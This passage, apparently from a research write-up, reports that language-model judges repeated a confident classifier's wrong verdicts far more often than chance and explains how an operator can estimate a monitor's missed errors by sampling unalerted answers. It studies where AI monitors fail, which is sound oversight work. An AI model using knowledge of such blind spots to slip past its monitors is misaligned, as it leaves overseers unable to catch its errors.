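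Real judges may repeat each other's errors even more often. Besides the three language models, Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing out reasoning. On the seven panels graded mainly on ordered scales, they selected the 84 verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong. The language models repeated Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Human raters had also disagreed about many of these items, which explains some of the overlap. Using Jev first and passing uncertain cases to a language model saved money but, in most conditions, raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

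An operator can measure false alarms from the alerts that reviewers read anyway. To estimate how many errors the monitor misses, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the answers that raised no alert.
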